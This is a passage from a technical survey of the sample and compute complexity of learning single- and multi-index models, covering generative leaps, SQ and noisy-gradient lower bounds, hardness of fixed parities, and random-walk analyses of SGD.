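Many practitioners rescale all inputs to the same length. This makes the factor |x|² − d − 4 constant, and a degree-2 method then needs about d³ examples instead of d² when k* = 4. Other methods still succeed with d^(k*/2) examples, but the minimum running time rises from about d^(k*/2+1) to d^k*, or from 10⁹ to 10¹² operations when k* = 4 and d = 1,000.

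Joshi and colleagues use this to explain why online SGD is inefficient on Gaussian data. Its progress hardly changes if every input has the same length, so it makes no use of the differences in length. Among methods that ignore length, its running time is optimal.

For other symmetric distributions, the degree that needs the fewest examples may not be the one that needs the fewest operations. In one constructed mixture, a learner can use d⁵ examples and d¹⁰ operations, or d⁶ examples and d⁸ operations. The lower bounds suggest that no algorithm can achieve both d⁵ examples and d⁸ operations.

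### Several hidden directions

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the exponent to multi-index models with a fixed number r of hidden directions. The learner finds the directions in stages. It first finds the lowest degree at which the label carries information about the hidden projections z₁, …, z_r, and recovers the directions involved. It then adds the projections onto those directions to the label, and finds the lowest degree at which this larger label carries information about the remaining projections. The generative leap, also written k*, is the largest degree needed at any stage.

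A small staircase shows the effect. Let s_i be the sign of z_i. The product s₁s₂s₃ has a leap of 3, because its ±1 label has no correlation with any polynomial of lower degree. Now take

y = s₁ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₂s₃.

This equals 3 only when all three signs are positive, so the average input among examples with y = 3 points along u₁ + u₂ + u₃. It equals −3 only when s₁ is negative and the other two are positive, so the average input among examples with y = −3 points along −u₁ + u₂ + u₃. The learner obtains u₁ and u₂ + u₃ from these averages, but cannot yet separate u₂ from u₃. In the second stage, it selects the examples with y = 1 and z₁ > 0. In these examples, s₃ is always negative and s₂ is positive half the time, so their average input separates u₂ from u₃. Each stage needs only degree 1, so k* = 1.

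Damian and colleagues proved that about d^max(1, k*/2) examples are enough to find all the directions, and that low-degree tests need this many, up to smaller factors. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 examples for the product and 1,000 for the staircase.

Their algorithm can't use the partial trace. For s₁s₂s₃, summing over equal indices produces inner products between different hidden directions, which are zero if the directions are perpendicular. Instead, the algorithm arranges the degree-k Hermite polynomials of each input in a matrix φ(x) with d rows, and averages

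φ(x_i)φ(x_j)ᵀ K(y_i, y_j)

over all pairs of different examples. The kernel K measures the similarity of two labels, and using it has the same effect as combining infinitely many label transformations, so the learner doesn't have to choose one. The leading eigenvectors give the next group of directions. Leaving out the pairs with i = j is essential. With them, the method would need about d^((2k−1)/3) examples, or 100,000 instead of 32,000 for the product of three signs.

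Large leaps are unusual. Polynomials, intersections of halfspaces and all continuous piecewise-linear functions, including ReLU networks of any depth with or without constant terms, have k* of at most 2. A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough to find the hidden directions of a fixed ReLU network, even when its neurons cancel in a way that defeats correlational learners. Damian and colleagues also proved that, for any nonconstant target, applying almost any linear map to the hidden projections gives a leap of at most 2.

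That result is of little use for estimating how many examples are needed in a particular dimension, because k* depends only on which coefficients are exactly zero. Replacing the link function g(z) = z² exp(−z²) with g(1.01z) lowers k* from 4 to 2, but the average of y(z² − 1) is then only about −0.0025. By the same eigenvalue estimate as before, a degree-2 method in 1,000 dimensions would need about 2.6 million examples to detect it, five times as many as the degree-4 method. The degree-2 method needs fewer examples only above about 5,000 dimensions.

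The constants can also grow quickly with r. Suppose the label is z₁² + … + z_{r−1}² plus the sign of the product z₁z₂⋯z_r. The sum of squares makes it easy to find the subspace that contains the first r − 1 directions, but it doesn't distinguish the individual axes within that subspace. The learner must identify those axes before it can find the last direction. Damian and colleagues conjecture that this takes at least d·exp(r) examples.

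Proving SQ bounds for several directions is harder, because SQ algorithms can't perform some spectral calculations efficiently. In two 2025 papers, Ilias Diakonikolas, Giannis Iakovidis, Daniel Kane and colleagues studied robust learning, where the labels need not follow the model exactly but the learner must still predict nearly as well as the best multi-index function. According to Damian and colleagues, the SQ lower bounds in these papers correspond to about d^(m/2) examples. Here m equals k* for single-index models, and Damian and colleagues believe it equals the generative leap in general. The corresponding algorithms use d^O(m) examples, which leaves a polynomial gap, but their guarantees make the dependence on r and the target error explicit.

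### When the number of features grows

The generative leap assumes that r stays fixed as d grows. Kazusato Oko and colleagues, in *Learning sum of diverse features*, let the number of directions M grow like a power of d:

y = [f₁(v₁·x) + … + f_M(v_M·x)]/√M + noise.

The directions v_i are nearly perpendicular, and each f_i is a polynomial. Each term alone has a generative exponent of at most 2, so an SQ algorithm could learn it from about d examples. For the sum, however, they proved that the required tolerance can be smaller than d^(−ρ) for any chosen ρ, if the polynomials' degree is high enough. By the heuristic, this corresponds to d^(2ρ) examples, although the model has only about Md parameters.

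The problem is hard because the learner can transform only the sum, not its individual terms. Removing one term changes the label by f(v·x)/√M. Label noise smooths every query, so the effect of this change on the answer is a series in f/√M, f²/M, f³/M^(3/2) and so on. Oko and colleagues showed that for some polynomials f, the powers f, f², …, f^K are all uncorrelated with the Hermite polynomials of degrees 1 to L. The first K terms of the series then carry no low-degree information about v, and the later terms are tiny because M is large. With M = 100, the seventh power has a weight of 10⁻⁷. With a single feature, high powers are not scaled down in this way, and some power always reveals the direction.

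Such polynomials are complicated, and the explicit example for K = L = 2 has degree 20. Hermite polynomials suffice for the correlational bound, which corresponds to about M·d^(ℓ*/2) examples, as if the learner had to solve M separate single-index problems. For M up to nearly √d, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time by online SGD learns a large class of these sums from about M·d^(ℓ*−1) examples.

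### Can trained networks reach the general bound?

When the link function is a polynomial, training on reused data can learn single-index models with k* of at most 2 from close to d examples. For larger k*, Lee and colleagues proved that this kind of training succeeds with about d^(k*−1) examples. For z² exp(−z²), that guarantee is d³ examples, no better than one-pass SGD.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the first gradient-based algorithm for two-layer networks that matches d^max(1, k*/2), up to logarithmic factors, for every k*. A specially designed random loss supplies the label transformation. The activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree k*, so the learner must know k* but not the full link function.

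At each step, the algorithm makes many randomly perturbed copies of every neuron and averages their gradients. Each copy keeps only a small part, of order d^(−1/4), of the neuron's current direction. Because the copies are nearly perpendicular and the activation has no lower-degree terms, they respond almost independently to the same example, so most of the sampling noise cancels in the average while the signal along u remains. The smoothed loss in 2023 had the same purpose.

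The method in the theorem needs far more computation than the partial trace. With k* = 4 and d = 1,000, it uses on the order of 30 million copies of each neuron and about 3 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 10⁹ for the partial trace. In an experiment on z² exp(−z²), the number of examples needed for a given alignment grew roughly as d², in agreement with the theorem.

Chen and colleagues also show that the method can need fewer examples when u is sparse. If only s coordinates of u are nonzero, with s much smaller than √d, a different perturbation reduces the requirement to about s^k* examples, which matches an SQ lower bound they prove for this case. With k* = 4, s = 10 and d = 10,000, that is on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

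Gradient training of a network can therefore reach the general SQ rate. However, the proof for k* above 2 relies on a designed loss, a chosen activation and the perturbation step, none of which is part of ordinary SGD. The proof also covers only one hidden direction, and a spectral algorithm, rather than gradient training, attains the rate for the generative leap.

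## Lower bounds for the noise that SGD really has, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 theorems extend SQ lower bounds to SGD's own random errors only when minibatches are huge and rounding is coarse. Some later work adds Gaussian noise to the population gradient, which removes the adversary but still changes the algorithm. Other work analyses unmodified SGD without an oracle.

### Using symmetry to show that a single target is hard

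Besides the adversary, SQ bounds have another weakness. They show that every learner fails on some target in a family, but not that any particular target is hard. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used the symmetry of ordinary networks to show that many particular targets are hard for them.

Rotating all the inputs to a fully connected network has the same effect as rotating its first-layer weights. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so a network that can learn f(x) can learn f(gx) equally well for every rotation g. Therefore, if no such network can learn the whole family of rotated targets, none can learn f. The same argument works with permutations and sign flips of the input coordinates when the initial weights come from other symmetric distributions.

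Let C be the largest average squared correlation that any single function, scaled to have mean square 1, can have with a random member of the family. The network trains for T steps on the population squared loss, with the gradient of its output clipped to length R. Each step adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. If the input distribution has the same symmetry, the probability that the final loss is at least ε below the loss of always predicting 0 is at most

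ηR√(TC)/(2σ) + C/ε.

The first term compares the informative part of the gradient, whose typical size is R√C, with the noise. The second allows for a lucky guess.

Permuting the inputs can turn the parity of 50 particular bits out of 100 into any of about 10²⁹ parities, so C is about 10⁻²⁹. Even if ηR is a thousand times σ and training runs for a million steps, the first term is below two in a billion. But permutations leave the parity of all 100 bits unchanged, and sign flips at most reverse its sign, so C is 1 and the theorem gives no information.

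For a general function of d bits, C is the largest value, over all sizes k, of the function's average squared correlation with the k-bit parities. Abbe and Boix-Adserà deduce that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks with symmetric initial weights can do noticeably better than predicting 0 only if the target has a noticeable correlation with some parity of very few bits or of almost all bits. A suitable two-layer network is enough in all these cases, so extra depth doesn't help with this limited goal.

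The same theorem extends the leap results to networks of any depth, including residual networks. If a target on d bits has leap L, reaching a small error takes on the order of d^L steps when η, R and σ are constants. This exceeds the d^(L−1) steps of the leap conjecture, but the noise is also larger than in SGD. When a single-example gradient of length R is spread over about d weights, each entry has size about R/√d. If σ is set to ηR/√d, the bound falls to d^(L−1).

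Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved a conditional lower bound for SGD without added noise. The target is the sum of all d input bits, each ±1, modulo 8, and the labels contain Gaussian noise. If a fully connected network with symmetric initial weights could learn this function, it could also learn it after the signs of an unknown set of input bits were flipped. The second task is at least as hard as learning parities from noisy labels, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Under that assumption, SGD can't learn the target accurately in polynomial time, even with minibatches or a fixed training sample. The result covers SGD's actual noise, but unlike an SQ bound, it depends on an unproved assumption.

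### One fixed parity

The case of the parity of all the bits remained open, although ordinary networks with Gaussian initial weights fail to learn it in experiments. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that noisy gradient descent fails on any fixed parity of sufficiently many bits, including this one. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and Gaussian initial weights, trained with the correlation loss −y f(x). The average of this loss is 0 for a network that outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. No such theorem can cover every network, because someone could choose initial weights that already compute the parity.

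For a parity of k bits, the loss after T steps is within e^(−k/18) of 0, except with probability at most

(η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)e^(−k/18).

Training therefore needs a number of steps exponential in k, unless the learning rate is exponentially larger than the noise. The theorem's constants are far from practical. With 1,000 neurons, 1,200 inputs, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it requires k to be at least 1,124, but in the 2017 experiments training already failed at around 30 bits.

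The proof shows that the gradient is tiny for almost all weights. Apart from the factor x, a neuron's gradient is the average of χ_S(x) over the inputs that activate it:

F(w) = E[χ_S(x) 1(w·x > 0)].

We can find the average of F(w)² over random Gaussian weights by introducing a second independent input x′. The probability that both inputs activate the neuron depends only on the angle between them and is a sum of powers of x·x′/d. Multiplying by χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) and averaging removes every power below k, because each factor x·x′ can supply only one of the k matching pairs x_i x′_i. For the parity of all 21 bits, the lowest remaining power has an average of 21!/21²¹, or about 9 × 10⁻⁹. In general, the average of F(w)² is below 6e^(−k/4).

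The gradient is not tiny everywhere. When all the weights are equal, F(w) can be of order 1/√k, which is consistent with the success of ±1 initial weights on the same task. The proof must therefore show that training is unlikely to reach such a region. Shoshani and Shamir compare training with a second process that ignores every gradient shorter than e^(−k/18). The added noise makes the two processes nearly impossible to tell apart. The second process is a random walk until it reaches a gradient of length at least e^(−k/18), which happens within T steps with probability at most (T + 1)e^(−k/18).

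This comparison works only if the distribution of the weights is the same in every direction. With the squared loss, the proof works only for a single neuron, where the additional term in the gradient just shrinks w towards zero. In a larger network, the neurons affect one another, which may break the symmetry. SGD's own noise is not symmetric, so the proof doesn't extend to it. Shoshani and Shamir nevertheless conjecture that SGD fails to learn parities for an extremely broad class of architectures.

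### Problems where SQ bounds overstate the cost

Random errors can be much less harmful than adversarial ones of the same size. Barzilai and Shamir describe three problems in which gradient methods need far fewer examples than SQ reasoning suggests.

The first task is to estimate the mean of a random d × d matrix. The matrices have operator norm at most 1, and error is measured in the same norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a unit vector. A 2019 bound by Jerry Li and colleagues shows that an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks like an inverse power of d. Under the heuristic, that tolerance corresponds to a polynomial number of examples. But averaging about log d matrices is enough to reach any fixed error. SGD can compute this average, because with the loss −trace(WX) each step adds a multiple of the transposed example to W.

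In the spiked Wigner model, each example is a d × d matrix vvᵀ plus independent standard Gaussian noise in every entry, and the learner must find the unit vector v. An SQ bound by Dudeja and Hsu corresponds to about d² examples, while gradient methods need only about d. The difference arises near the start of training. If w is a random unit vector, the population gradient of wᵀXw is 2(v·w)v, whose entries are of order 1/d. An adversary with a slightly larger tolerance can replace every entry with zero, and a tolerance of 1/d corresponds to d² examples. Real sampling errors don't cancel the signal like this. Averaging n matrices leaves noise with an operator norm of about 2√(d/n), which is smaller than the signal's norm of 1 once n exceeds a small multiple of d.

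In the third problem, the input has d random ±1 bits, and the label is a copy of one of them, y = x_i. The learner must find i. Barzilai and Shamir let it ask for the average of a whole vector at once, as a gradient step does. The vector has length at most 1, and the oracle's answer may be off by a vector of Euclidean length up to τ. They prove that the learner needs at least τ²d/2 queries to succeed with probability above ½ + 1/d. The proof is a version of the earlier counting argument.

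A natural query is yx/√d. Its i-th coordinate is always 1/√d because y x_i = 1. Every other coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so the true average has a single nonzero entry, 1/√d. For d = 1,000,000 that entry is 0.001, so an oracle with a tolerance of 0.001 can answer with the zero vector. By the heuristic, the learner needs about a million examples.

In fact 40 examples are enough, because the learner can look for the coordinate that was positive in every one. A wrong coordinate passes this test with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so the chance that at least one of the million wrong coordinates passes is about one in a million. Barzilai and Shamir cite a 2020 result by Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth in which SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network also finds the coordinate in about log d steps.

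The SQ prediction fails because it measures error by Euclidean length. After 40 examples, the error vector has a length of about 0.16, which is about 160 times the length of the true average. But this error is spread evenly over a million coordinates, about 0.00016 in each, so the entry of 0.001 stands out. An adversary with the same total error could concentrate it on that entry and hide it.

An oracle that limits the error in each coordinate separately gives a much better estimate. The learner can query the average of y x_j for every j with a tolerance of 0.4, since the true answers are 1 for the relevant bit and 0 for the others. By the Hoeffding formula from the first section, about 240 examples are enough to answer all one million queries with 99% confidence. This case is therefore evidence against measuring gradient error by its total length, and much weaker evidence against the standard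 scalar oracle.

### Weights that move like a random walk

Barzilai and Shamir replace the oracle with a direct analysis of SGD on single fresh examples. Consider one neuron with weights w. Its output depends on the input only through w·x, so the gradient on example t is a multiple a_t x_t of the input. After T steps,

w_T = w_0 − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T).

Suppose every a_t is 1 and the inputs are standard Gaussians with d = 10,000. After a million steps, the sum has a component of about 1,000 along any fixed direction u and a total length of about 100,000. The alignment of w with u is then about 0.01, or 1/√d, the same as for a random vector. More steps don't change this ratio, because the component and the length both grow like √T.

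In real training, a_t depends on the current example and, through the weights, on all earlier ones. SGD can learn u only through this dependence. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the random-walk picture still roughly holds under two conditions. First, the population gradient, which is the average of a_t x_t, must be very small while w is not aligned with u. Second, rare, very large values must not dominate the multipliers a_t, because the length of w grows with the typical size of a_t, but the bound on its component along u depends on the largest possible size.

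The gradient condition number compares these two sizes. For a first layer with m neurons, let g_t be the list of m derivatives of the loss with respect to the neurons' weighted sums on example t, and let G be an upper bound on its length. Then

κ_T = G² / min E[(v·g_t)²],

where the average is over the next example, and the minimum is over all steps up to T and all unit vectors v. For one neuron, this is the largest possible value of a_t² divided by its smallest average during training.

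The main theorem covers any network whose first operation on the input is a linear layer, and the later layers may train by any method. It measures alignment as the cosine of the smallest angle between the span of the first-layer weight vectors and the hidden subspace. Let ψ(A) be an upper bound on the length of the first layer's population gradient when the alignment is at most A, and let κ be an upper bound on κ_T. For r hidden directions and a failure probability δ, define

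A* = C√(κmr log(Tdr/δ)/d),

where C is a constant. If

T ≤ 1/ψ(A*)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the alignment stays below A* throughout the T steps. The theorem also requires d to be at least of order κ²m², and η to be at most of order 1/(κ²√(md)), up to logarithmic factors.

The square in the condition on T comes from the same balance of drift and noise as in the earlier calculation for online SGD. Over T steps, the drift along u is at most ηTψ, while the random walk contributes about η√T. The proof applies this comparison step by step, using the fact that a small alignment keeps the gradient small, which keeps the next alignment small.

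### Periodic targets and the information exponent

Shamir's 2016 theorem on periodic targets relied on errors that remove exactly the informative part of the gradient. The new theorem needs no such errors. The target is y = sin(u·x), where u has length √d, and the network is a sum of m neurons φ(w_j·x), trained with the correlation loss and a learning rate of at most 1/d. When the alignment is A, each neuron's population gradient is at most about

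√d · exp(−d(1 − A²)/2).

This is exponentially small unless the neuron already points almost exactly along u. Barzilai and Shamir conclude that, for large enough d, SGD makes essentially no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2m·exp(−d^(1/3)). Over those steps, the change in the loss is exponentially small in d relative to the size of the neurons' outputs. Using the sine function itself as φ doesn't help, even with any polynomial number of neurons.

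The number of steps eventually exceeds any polynomial in d, but it grows slowly at first. It is about 22,000 for d = 1,000 and about 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000. The proof also works with any exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3.

The second application concerns targets whose hidden directions have a fixed length. When the information exponent is ℓ*, the population gradient is at most of order A^(ℓ*−1). With A of order 1/√d, the limit on T becomes d^(ℓ*−1), up to logarithmic factors. A separate argument gives order d when ℓ* = 1, so in general one-pass SGD needs about

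d^max(ℓ*−1, 1)

examples before its loss improves noticeably. For a product of r bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to a different hidden direction, ℓ* is at least r, so SGD needs at least about d^(r−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues had already found this rate for a single neuron, and Chen and colleagues still attributed it to them in June 2026. The new bound doesn't require the weights to have a fixed length and, for ℓ* of 3 or more, raises the limit on the learning rate from about d^(−ℓ*/2) to about 1/√d. For ℓ* = 4 and d = 10,000, the limit rises from 10⁻⁸ to about 0.01. A typical input has length √d, so a single step at the new limit can move a neuron by about its initial length. Raising the learning rate as far as this limit therefore can't close the gap between online SGD and the correlational bound of d^(ℓ*/2).

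### Which networks and training methods the theorems cover

Both applications use the correlation loss, although the main theorem allows others. With the squared loss, the population gradient also contains the label-free term E[f(x)∇f(x)]. This term may not be small when the weights are unaligned, so the condition on ψ can fail even though the term carries no information about the target. The two losses nearly agree only at the start of training, so the proof doesn't apply to the squared loss.

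The two-layer networks are sums of neurons with no output weights. With the correlation loss, each neuron's updates don't depend on the other neurons, so the proof can treat them one at a time and allow the width to be any polynomial in d. This also makes κ_T easy to bound, and for a ReLU neuron and the sine target it is at most 16. The same proof works for other common activations, including the sigmoid and GeLU.

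For deeper networks, Barzilai and Shamir assume a bound on κ_T instead of proving one. They argue that κ_T should not grow with d, because it depends only on the m weighted sums, and that techniques such as batch normalisation help keep gradients well behaved. But κ_T does grow with the width. The average squares of g_t in m perpendicular directions add up to at most G², so the smallest is at most G²/m and κ_T is at least m. Since the theorem requires d to be at least of order κ²m², it covers deep networks only if the first layer has at most about d^(1/4) neurons, which is about ten for d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

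The target must also be bounded, which excludes polynomials such as h_4(u·x). The rate depends on ℓ* and not on the leap, so the theorem can be weak for targets that SGD learns in stages. If one term of the target makes the first direction easy to find, ℓ* is 1 and the bound is only of order d, however hard the remaining directions are to find.

The proofs assume that SGD uses one fresh example per step. Barzilai and Shamir expect minibatches to reduce the number of steps but not the total number of examples. The theorem does not cover training that reuses examples, because the next input is then no longer independent of the weights. It also does not cover training that transforms the labels first. The generative exponent gives the more relevant limit for both kinds of training.

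The theorem is consistent with the fact that the synthetic network learns parities by SGD, because κ_T is infinite for that network. The gradients of some of its neurons vanish once those neurons have stored an example, which makes the denominator of κ_T zero. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether κ_T is large only in such artificial constructions or also in some standard networks.
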